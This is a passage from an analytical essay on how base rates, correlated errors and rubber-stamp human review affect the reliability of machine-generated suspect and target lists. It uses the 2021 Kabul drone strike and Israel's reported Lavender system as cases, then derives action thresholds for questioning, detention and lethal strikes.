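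| After a second stage that reuses the same data | 248 | 2,750 | 8% |

An official would see two positive results in either case, and the second check might have performed very well in its own tests.

A much smaller overlap can still greatly reduce the PPV. Suppose only 5% of the first stage's errors are reporters, traders and others who also look like couriers to the second check, and that it flags 90% of them while clearing nearly all of the other 95%. About 270 innocent people are then flagged along with the 248 couriers, and the PPV is 48%. Senator's example is equally sensitive to overlap. If his second classifier also flagged half of the first one's 150,000 errors, the share of correct flags would fall from 91% to about 2%.

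Senator acknowledged that layers of security work best when they have "uncorrelated errors". The National Research Council doubted that anyone could check whether the errors are uncorrelated for terrorism. An analyst might combine a money transfer, a purchase of explosives and a rise in air travel, but the events these clues should predict are so rare that nobody can measure how the clues are correlated.

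### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The same problem arises when the second stage is people watching a suspect. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bombing by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla that the military believed was carrying explosives. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, lists seven children among the dead, and the youngest was two.

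General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, described the operation at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted with the drone surveillance. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K would use a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to the group when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed it for eight hours.

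The men in the car collected a bag, picked up a passenger with another bag, and went to a building that housed the office of an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. At 11:19 they unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the men loaded the boot with items that analysts thought were explosives. The driver then dropped off his passengers one by one and pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. When a man walked up to the car, analysts took him for a co-conspirator, and the missile struck at 4:53.

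New York Times reporters found that Ahmadi worked for the aid group. His first stop was his boss's home, where he picked up a laptop. The containers held water for his family, and the courtyard was at his own home. McKenzie maintained that the first compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K because rockets were launched from it the next day, but later in the same briefing he said they came from "near" it. That difference matters in a crowded city, where a house near the launch site may have no connection to ISIS-K.

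Officials had also cited a large second explosion as a sign that the car carried explosives. Reporters on the ground disproved this, according to The Intercept (2021). In its own review, the military could not rule out a small amount of explosive, but concluded that the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the strike, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), though Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child at the time. He found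 no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

According to The Washington Times (2021), Said called the mistaken conclusion "not unreasonable" and warned against drawing lessons about other drone strikes from one carried out in such haste and danger. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he reached his findings. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, because McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", and more hours of watching would have given analysts more ordinary acts to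 misread.

### How many innocent drivers did the same things?

The strength of each act as evidence depended on how often innocent drivers in Kabul did the same thing. Driving a white Corolla matched the tip, but it would have matched for any innocent driver of one too. In a Yellowstone Public Radio interview (2022), the journalist Azmat Khan called the model "extremely common" and said that confirmation bias had contributed to the misidentification. Stopping at the suspect compound was better evidence because few cars did so, but its strength depended on how many of the people who stopped there had nothing to do with ISIS-K.

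Most of what the driver did next was ordinary work. Suppose analysts initially put the probability that the car was a bomb at 1%, and judged that each of five later acts (collecting bags, carrying passengers, stopping at offices, loading containers and meeting a man in a courtyard) was three times as likely for a bomber as for an innocent driver. If they treated the acts as independent, they would multiply the odds by 3 five times, a factor of 243, and the probability would rise to 71%.

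But the driver's job at a charity could account for nearly everything they saw. If 1 innocent driver in 20 had a job that involved doing all five things on a normal day, the acts together could not have a likelihood ratio above 20, so the suspicion would rise to 17% at most. These figures are invented, but the military had no real ones. McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people that day, but none as closely as the men in this car. Following even a few other white Corollas for a day would have shown how many also carried passengers and containers.

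As McKenzie described it, the report about supplies concerned a cell leader, not this car. Analysts linked it to the car because of the timing, so it was weaker as separate confirmation than it looked, even though its source may well have been independent of the drones. Sixty reports in 36 hours is about 13 every eight hours, so a busy driver had many chances to do something that seemed to match one of them.

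An observation can support a suspicion only if the opposite observation would have weakened it. If loading containers suggests a bomb, then driving off with an empty boot should suggest there isn't one. If analysts would have taken the empty boot to mean that the driver had already delivered the bomb, they learn nothing from looking. To guard against this, they can write down, before they start watching, what an innocent driver would probably do and what would count against the suspicion.

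### Checking whether a second source is independent

A reviewer can begin by tracing both pieces of evidence to their sources. Two reports may come from one informant, and two scores may be based on data from the same phone. Repeating a test has the same problem. In 2003 a computing society warned that a 99.9% accurate system would wrongly flag as many as 3 million Americans a year if it checked everyone monthly. Jensen and colleagues replied that this estimate could be up to ten times too high, because the system would keep flagging many of the same people. By the same reasoning, a person flagged in twelve successive months may be flagged each time because of an unusual job, so the last eleven flags add little to the first.

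It also matters what the second analyst already knew. Someone who has heard that a car belongs to a bomber will interpret its cargo differently, even when looking through a different camera. An independent source can therefore still be interpreted in light of the first report, as happened with the supplies report in Kabul.

Evidence from separate sources can still share an innocent explanation. A reporter's phone records, bank transfers and border crossings come from three organisations, but his job affects all of them. A reviewer should therefore look for the most ordinary way of life that would explain everything in the file, and estimate how many people live that way. The most valuable new evidence is something that way of life would not explain. Explosives in a car are far stronger evidence than another day of unusual travel, because hardly any aid workers or traders carry explosives.

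An agency can test directly whether the second check repeats the first stage's mistakes by running it on people whom the first stage flagged and investigators later cleared. If the second check flags half of them but only 0.45% of randomly chosen innocent people, it is repeating those mistakes. For 90% of the final flags to be right in the imaginary country, the second check can flag no more than 0.5% of the people the first stage flagged wrongly. By the rule of three, showing this would require running the second check on about 600 cleared people and finding that it flags none of them. An agency that keeps no record of the people it clears cannot run this test and has no grounds for multiplying the two ratios.

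## Human review of machine-made target lists

Human approval makes a machine-made target list more accurate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones. Governments often defend machine-made flags by pointing out that a person approves each one. The most detailed public account of such reviews comes from Gaza, where an Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name.

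### How officers described Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the investigation with Local Call, a Hebrew-language site.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. The list had a few dozen names, and officers cross-checked the evidence against each man. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it did not know who they were.

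The Israeli army used a program called Lavender to find suspected militants. The program drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Its developers had trained it on known members. +972 Magazine does not list the features Lavender used, but it cites a 2021 book on building such a "target machine" and attributes the book to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book's examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

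About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged 90% of them correctly identified. The army then approved the lists for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. For junior targets they checked only that the person was male, because neither Hamas nor Islamic Jihad has women in its military wing. A senior officer known as B. said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program then tracked the marked men and alerted officers when the men came home, where the air force bombed them.

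The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but its length was not fixed. B. said that officers lowered the threshold when they ran out of targets, because commanders kept shouting for more. A broader definition of a Hamas operative led Lavender to also mark police officers and civil defence workers. Others it marked by mistake included militants' relatives and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking the target's sex could not catch this mistake, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family.

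Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. The 37,000 figure is not the number of people attacked, and B. said the army killed thousands. The officers disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, but by the other accounts the army first approved the lists for general use at about that time.

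### The Israeli military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a statement to The Guardian (*‘The machine did it coldly’*, 2024), the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the intelligence unit's AI centre. He described a system that learned from lists of known militants, rated other Palestinians by how closely they resembled them, and had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He did not discuss how the army would use such a system in the war that followed, so the lecture supports the officers' account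 of the scores but not their account of the reviews.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA* opened in Venice with testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, as Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reported. Abraham co-directed the film, so it does not independently confirm his earlier report. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that only humans select and approve strikes. A military official then said that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had all worked in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, the military repeated that Lavender assists analysts and is not a list of approved targets, as Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*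 (2026) reported.

The statement that humans decide does not contradict B, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is still a human making the decision. These replies give no figures for how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected. The point about seven stages is stronger, because officers in the first stage might not have known about later checks. But the October rebuttal also said that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, while other staff plan the strikes and commanders decide whether to carry them out. If so, the later stages may cover the weapon, the timing and the risk to civilians without anyone checking again whether the man is a militant.

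### What the 90% measures

The check sampled people whom Lavender had marked and counted how many were members, so it estimated the positive predictive value (PPV). If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 marked people, about 33,300 entries were right and 3,700 were wrong.

The 3,700 wrong entries came from about 2.27 million residents who were not militants, so the false positive rate was about 0.16%. A rate of 10% would have put about 227,000 of them on the list. The check could not measure sensitivity, because that would have required finding militants whom Lavender had missed.

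A PPV of 90% is much easier to reach in Gaza than in a search for couriers. Before the war, American and Israeli officials estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to The Guardian. The higher figure gives a base rate of 1.3%, or about 1 in 77, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the couriers in the imaginary country. Lavender would need a likelihood ratio of about 680 for 90% of its flags to be right, while the courier search would need almost 900,000. With a ratio of 680, fewer than 1% of the courier flags would be right. Targets in Gaza are not rare enough to imply that nearly all of Lavender's flags are wrong, and the 90% deserves to be taken seriously.

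Sampling error is not a major problem. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 members, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 wrong entries on the full list. How the staff defined a correct answer matters more. +972 Magazine first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and later as the share who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a policeman might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who judged the sample were as loose, they would have counted some of the program's mistakes as correct.

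The prewar estimate is another reason for caution, because the 33,300 correct entries would exceed the whole estimated membership of Hamas's military wing. Members of Islamic Jihad would account for some of the difference, and the estimate may have been too low. Otherwise, Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, and a broad definition of membership seems more likely.

The staff may also have drawn their sample when the threshold was higher. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. The PPV for the whole list falls to 76%, with 8,800 wrong entries. People just below a threshold are normally less likely to be militants than those above it, so the staff need a new sample each time the threshold is lowered.

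Even a correct entry can lead officers to the wrong man. One officer said that Gazans changed phones "all the time" during the war, so a phone that belonged to a militant on the day of the check might belong to his brother a week later. If 90% of the entries were correct and officers found the right man for 95% of those, only about 86% of the strikes would be aimed at a militant.

### How much a reviewer can add

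Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls the share of wrong flags that a reviewer rejects the detection rate. Write *d* for this rate and *r* for the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The review then changes the odds that a flag is right as follows:

odds after review = odds before review × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

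A reviewer who approves every name leaves the odds that a listed person is a real target unchanged. So does one who rejects a fifth of the names at random, because that removes the same share of correct and mistaken names on average. An army therefore cannot show that its reviews work by reporting how many names its reviewers rejected.

The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct flag. The starting PPVs of 10% and 1% are roughly what the NSA's courier detector would have if Pakistan had 1,000 or 100 couriers, respectively.

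| Share of wrong flags rejected | PPV if it starts at 90% | PPV if it starts at 10% | PPV if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 99% | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | 50% |

A reviewer who catches few errors barely changes the list. On Lavender's list, rejecting a tenth of the 3,700 wrong entries would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 still wrongly listed. For couriers, even a reviewer who caught nine out of ten errors would leave a list on which about half or more of the names were wrong.

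The check that a target was male could catch a wrong entry only if the person was a woman. It would have raised the PPV from 90% to 91% if a tenth of the wrong entries were women, and to 95% if half were. B.'s description of phones passing to sons and brothers suggests that the share of women was much smaller than half.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another officer said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. B.'s argument has some force, since an angry reviewer could approve wrong names or add new ones. Wolf likewise sees no inherent reason for a system with AI to make more mistakes than people working alone. But the officers gave no error rate for the older method, so we can't tell from their accounts whether Lavender was an improvement. The risk that a grieving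 soldier will judge badly is also a reason to choose reviewers carefully and give them evidence to check, which takes longer than listening to a voice.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Von Felten and colleagues tested how people use advice from an AI biased towards a rare condition. They asked 46 adults in the UK, most with little medical knowledge, to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The symptoms were vague, and the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants first chose a disease, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Each participant judged 60 patients with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and 60 with an AI whose training cases were about 90% dengue.

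| | Balanced AI | AI skewed towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right: participant switched to the AI's answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, AI wrong: participant kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

The participants mostly stopped following the skewed AI, which protected them from some of its mistakes but also made them reject good advice. Its bias still affected them. Advice from the balanced AI cut the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed AI raised those odds by more than half. As they saw more patients with the skewed AI, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. An analyst who spends weeks approving flags might similarly come to see ordinary behaviour as suspicious, and would then no longer be an independent check.

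Von Felten and colleagues found little base rate neglect for dengue at the start, because participants chose it less often than a cold. That reading seems generous, since the odds of choosing dengue over a cold were still 0.63, even though participants had read in the instructions about only six locally acquired cases in Europe and that colds are the most common human disease. Participants treated influenza and colds as about equally likely, which the researchers did count as neglect.

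The experiment cannot show how often an intelligence analyst would overturn a wrong flag. The researchers chose cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time, far less often than Lavender was said to be. The participants were not professionals, and their mistakes harmed no one. They also judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, while Lavender's reviewers saw only people the program had already flagged. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so its result needs repeating.

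When a system is usually right, the greater danger may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much and so overlook its mistakes. B. said officers checked targets more fully at first, but checked only their sex after finding that Lavender was usually right. This resembles automation bias, but it was also the official procedure. Training officers to be more sceptical would not have helped much if they had neither the evidence nor the time to question the machine's suggestions.

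Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. Someone reviewing flags is looking for mistakes. A reviewer who sees 50 names a day from a list that is 90% right will meet about five wrong ones. If the list improves to 99%, he will meet about one every two days and may become worse at noticing it. The effect might be weaker for files than for images, but an agency should measure again what share of mistakes its reviewers catch whenever its system improves.

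### Wolf's stages of verification

The law of war requires more than a person's final approval of a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake. He uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming that the reports about it are true. The table lists some of the reported problems beside his stages.

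| Stage | What the army has to decide | Reported problem with Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which classes of people it may lawfully attack | A definition of "operative" that sometimes took in police and civil defence workers |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort people into those classes | Automatic lists replaced individual investigations after one sample check |
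| Choice of features | Which characteristics indicate membership | Relatives and civil defence workers had similar patterns of communication |
| Classification | Whether this person belongs to the class | Officers checked only the person's sex |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this address is the one on the list | The militant's phone had passed to someone else |

Care at one stage of targeting cannot make up for carelessness at another. In Wolf's example, an army establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. A similar failure occurs when analysts correctly identify a militant but the air force bombs the man who now has his phone. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform usually classifies and locates him at the same time, but a system like Lavender separates these steps,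 so each needs its own check.

Most of the features such systems use are what Wolf calls proxy features. Changing phones, for example, matters only because it is supposed to correlate with membership of an armed group, and does not in itself make anyone a lawful target. The army therefore has to know how strong that correlation is, so Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a given combination of features picks out the wrong people.

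On Wolf's reading, the "feasible" precautions an army must take are those whose benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets, not every precaution that is possible. The benefit depends on how many mistakes there are to prevent. On a list of 37,000 names, a measure that halves the errors would spare 3,700 people if 20% of the entries were wrong, but only 185 if 1% were.

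Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses. He defines it in the usual way, as the share of non-targets that are wrongly flagged, but in his examples it is the share of flags that are wrong. In Gaza, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean about 22,700 wrong entries in the first sense, and 370 on a list of 37,000 in the second. A commander has to know which sense is meant before deciding whether a precaution is worth taking.

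### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

According to Wolf, a reviewer can look for mistakes by examining some of the data behind the flag and judging whether the conclusion looks right, or by checking something the system did not use, as the officers did with the target's sex. The first method requires enough time and a system the reviewer can understand. The second requires a fact that separates militants from the men who resemble them, such as who has been using the phone this week.

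How long a review takes depends partly on how many people do it. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. That is slow for an army at war but possible, and the army could begin with the men it planned to attack first. Wolf accepts that longer reviews mean fewer targets or more staff, and treats this as a drawback to weigh against the lives saved.

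Reviewers also need the raw evidence behind the score, including the calls, locations and reports, with their dates. If they can see that a score of 95 depends on a phone that changed hands last week, they have a reason to reject it that the number alone would not give them. They should record their own view of the evidence before they see the score, as von Felten and colleagues' participants did, so that an overseer can tell what they would have decided without the score.

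More time and evidence don't help a reviewer who cannot refuse a target. Lavender's users said they had to treat its results almost as an order, and commanders pressed them for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fierce critique of the war, argues that when approval takes seconds, a human signature reveals little about who is being killed. He notes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day. That total includes buildings, so it does not show how quickly officers reviewed people, but it does show how much pressure a reviewer who refused would have faced. A reviewer has real power to refuse only if a rejection takes the name off the list, nobody can restore it without new evidence, and there is no quota to fill. Names that a reviewer cannot decide on should also stay off the list.

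An agency can test its reviewers with the names of people whom the system flagged and investigators later cleared. It can mix these names in with the rest without telling the reviewers, and remove them before anyone can act on them. If reviewers approved all of 100 such names, their detection rate would be at most about 3% by the rule of three. On a list with 3,700 wrong entries, they would catch at most about 110.

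## How probable is probable enough to act

Even a careful review leaves some doubt about each name. If 90% of the names on a list are right, officials still have to decide whether that is enough to question, detain or kill a person on it. The answer depends on what a mistake would do to an innocent person and on what would happen if officials left a real target alone.

### The action threshold

Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, run a test or treat at once. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restated the simplest case, in which no further test is available. B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treatment to a patient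 who does not.

For a flagged person, B is the benefit of acting on a real target and H is the harm of acting on an innocent person. If *p* is the probability that the person is a target, acting is better on average than doing nothing when

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H

Moving the terms in *p* to the left gives *p* × (H + B) > H, so

action threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90%.

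Only the ratio of H to B matters, so an official can find the threshold by asking how many innocent people he would treat this way to reach one real target. Someone who would question 500 innocent people to reach one courier counts B as 500 times H, so his threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. This ratio and the others in the table are hypothetical. The PPVs of 1% and 10% are roughly what the NSA's courier detector would have had with 100 or 1,000 couriers in Pakistan, and the 90% comes from the Israeli army's check of Lavender.

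| Action | Most innocent people the official would accept | Threshold | PPV of 1% | PPV of 10% | PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of questions | 500 for each real target | 0.2% | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| A month in detention | 1 for every 3 real targets | 75% | Too low | Too low | Enough |
| Killing | 1 for every 19 real targets | 95% | Too low | Too low | Too low |

With a PPV of 1%, questioning 100 flagged people reaches one courier and wastes the time of 99 others, which is well within what this official would accept. Killing the same 100 people would mean 99 innocent deaths for one courier. The threshold also rises if questioning turns into something worse, such as the hour-long roadside stop and car search that Alek Schott went through in Texas.

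B is hardest to estimate for a killing. Suppose a man who is about to attack would kill ten people. If every life counts the same, killing him saves ten lives, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. But in the imaginary country of 55 million, only 1 associate of the armed group in 1,000 is an attacker. Killing an associate would therefore save a hundredth of a life on average, and the threshold would be 1 ÷ 1.01, or 99%. An agency that flags "associates" instead of "attackers" to make its flags more reliable also raises the threshold they have to pass.

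The probability and the benefit must therefore refer to the same thing. An official who combines a 50% chance that a man is an associate with the ten lives that an attacker would take will think a strike is easily justified when it is far from justified. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot, and so count that event in both the probability and the benefit.

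The formula can also account for moral views that a count of lives would miss. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by how many times worse the patient considers it than the harm of the disease. Many people believe that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one. If an official considers it ten times worse, the threshold for acting against the man who would kill ten people rises from 9% to 50%.

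### Adding bystanders

A strike may kill people other than its target. Suppose that *k* bystanders are likely to die whether or not the man is a target, and that each of their deaths counts as H. Acting is then better than doing nothing when

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H + *k* × H

which gives

action threshold = H × (1 + *k*) ÷ (H + B)

If killing a real target would save ten lives, the threshold is 9% with no bystanders, 55% with five and 91% with nine. With more than ten, it exceeds 100%. Once *k* × H is greater than B, the strike does more harm than good even if the attackers are certain of their target, so better intelligence about him cannot justify it. Likewise, a better diagnosis cannot justify a drug whose side effects outweigh its benefit even for patients who have the disease.

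The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that, early in the war in Gaza, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. For some senior commanders, they said, it allowed more than 100. The Israeli military has said it weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

If every death counts the same, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians can be justified only if the militant's death saves more than 15 lives. If the army is only 90% sure that the target is a militant, killing an actual militant has to save about 17. At the same certainty, the figure is about 22 for 20 expected civilian deaths and about 111 for 100. The average junior militant seems unlikely to have gone on to kill so many people. However, the reported numbers were upper limits, and many strikes may have killed fewer civilians. With two expected civilian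 deaths and 90% certainty, killing the militant would have to save between two and three lives.

Limits this high also mean that the accuracy of the list has almost no effect on how many civilians die. At a PPV of 90%, one target in ten is innocent, so a strike expected to kill 15 bystanders kills 15.1 innocent people on average. Raising the PPV to 99% would reduce this to 15.01.

A commander could object that the law of war does not count lives this way. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, which may include ending the war sooner. A larger B in the formula can represent that advantage, but the commander then has to say how large B is. If killing a junior militant saves one life on average, a commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths must value each civilian life at no more than a twentieth of the life saved, even when certain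 of the target.

### The number needed to detain

American judges jail some defendants before trial to stop them from committing violent crimes. Pollanen measures the effect on innocent people with the "number needed to detain", which is 1 ÷ PPV. It is adapted from medicine's "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a treatment for one to benefit. With a likelihood ratio of 4, typical of current tools, the number needed to detain depends on the base rate as follows.

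| Share of defendants who would commit a violent offence | PPV | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 8% | 13 |
| 1% | 4% | 25 |

At a base rate of 3%, courts would detain eight people who would not have committed a violent offence for each one who would. By the threshold formula, detaining them is justified only if preventing one offence is worth more than eight times the harm of jailing an innocent person.

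A harmless defendant gains nothing from jail, whereas patients usually accept a treatment because they might be the one who benefits. Nine may therefore look better than it should when compared with the number needed to treat for effective medical treatments, which Pollanen notes is between 3 and 100.

The measure assumes that detention always prevents the offence. If it prevented only half, courts would have to detain 18 people to prevent one offence, instead of 9. Pollanen cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the fact that some defendants happen to get stricter judges than others. Releasing defendants in borderline cases raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points, so courts would have to detain about 200 such people to prevent one violent crime. Defendants with a high-risk flag are probably more dangerous than borderline ones, so 200 is likely to be too high for them.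 Even so, the gap between 9 and 200 is a good reason to measure how many crimes detention prevents instead of assuming it.

Pollanen recommends that courts not use "high risk" labels to support high-confidence detention decisions if the PPV is below 20%. A threshold of 20% would mean that detaining one dangerous person is worth detaining four harmless ones. In a cost-benefit analysis that Pollanen cites, Stevenson and Mayson put the threshold well above 50%, which implies that jailing a harmless person does more harm than jailing a dangerous one does good.

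### What the law asks for

Courts rarely express their standards of proof as probabilities, but in a 1982 survey by McCauliff, American federal judges on average put "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, at about 55% and "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. Pollanen puts "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, above 95%. By the threshold formula, a 75% standard implies that a wrongful decision is three times as bad as a correct one is good, and a 95% standard implies that it is 19 times as bad.

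Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites an earlier survey in which judges disagreed about what probability "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. Almost a third said 100%, a standard under which a court could never convict anyone, while more than two-thirds said 95% or less.

"Reasonable suspicion", which lets American police stop someone briefly, is even vaguer. Officers must be able to point to specific facts that suggest a crime, but courts have not set a minimum probability. A flag that is right 1% of the time might justify a few questions under the threshold formula but not meet this legal standard.

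A legal standard of proof also sets how sure a judge must be of a conclusion, which can differ from how likely a crime is. Federal law allows detention before trial if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. A judge could be 75% sure of this about a defendant with only a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, if the judge considers 20% too dangerous. The law does not specify what chance is too dangerous, so Pollanen uses the legal standards only as analogies.

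In war, Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires that a person whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian. Taken literally, this would forbid attacking anyone whose status is in any doubt, and armies are rarely completely certain about enemies who wear no uniform. The United States has never ratified the protocol. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any such presumption until 2023, on the grounds that it would require more certainty than is realistic in war.

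The Department of Defense then revised the manual's guidance on the presumption of civilian status and verifying targets. In a second Lieber Institute article, also titled *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former military lawyer complained that the new text set no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. Commanders therefore know what to assume about someone when they have no evidence, but not how much evidence they need before they may treat him as an enemy.

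### American rules for strikes

Except in extraordinary circumstances, President Obama's rules for strikes outside war zones, in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), required "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which kept the requirement about non-combatants but let agencies propose exceptions. Officials blacked out the standard for the target's presence before publishing the document, but press reports have described it as "reasonable certainty".

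Neither document gives these phrases a number. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, called "near certainty" vague and permissive when criticising President Biden's later rules, which also used the phrase. If "near certainty" means 95%, one strike in 20 could kill or injure a civilian without anyone misapplying the rule.

The two requirements are also linked. If there is a 10% chance that the man in the car is a civilian, there is at least a 10% chance that the strike will kill a civilian. Near certainty that the strike will kill no civilians therefore requires near certainty that the target is not one, even if the rules require less certainty about where he is. Officials can miss this if they stop thinking of a man as a possible civilian once a system has flagged him.

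According to Kokotakis (2023), Biden's 2022 policy required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules, which were still in force when the White House sent Congress its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive that eased limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. In 2025 the administration also ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

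The general rule therefore still formally requires near certainty that civilians will not be harmed, but fewer people check whether commanders have met it. It is unclear whether the rule covers the strikes on boats alleged to be carrying drugs. The White House justifies those strikes as self-defence, and its report mentions no standard of certainty about the people on board.

### Can statistics alone justify harming someone?

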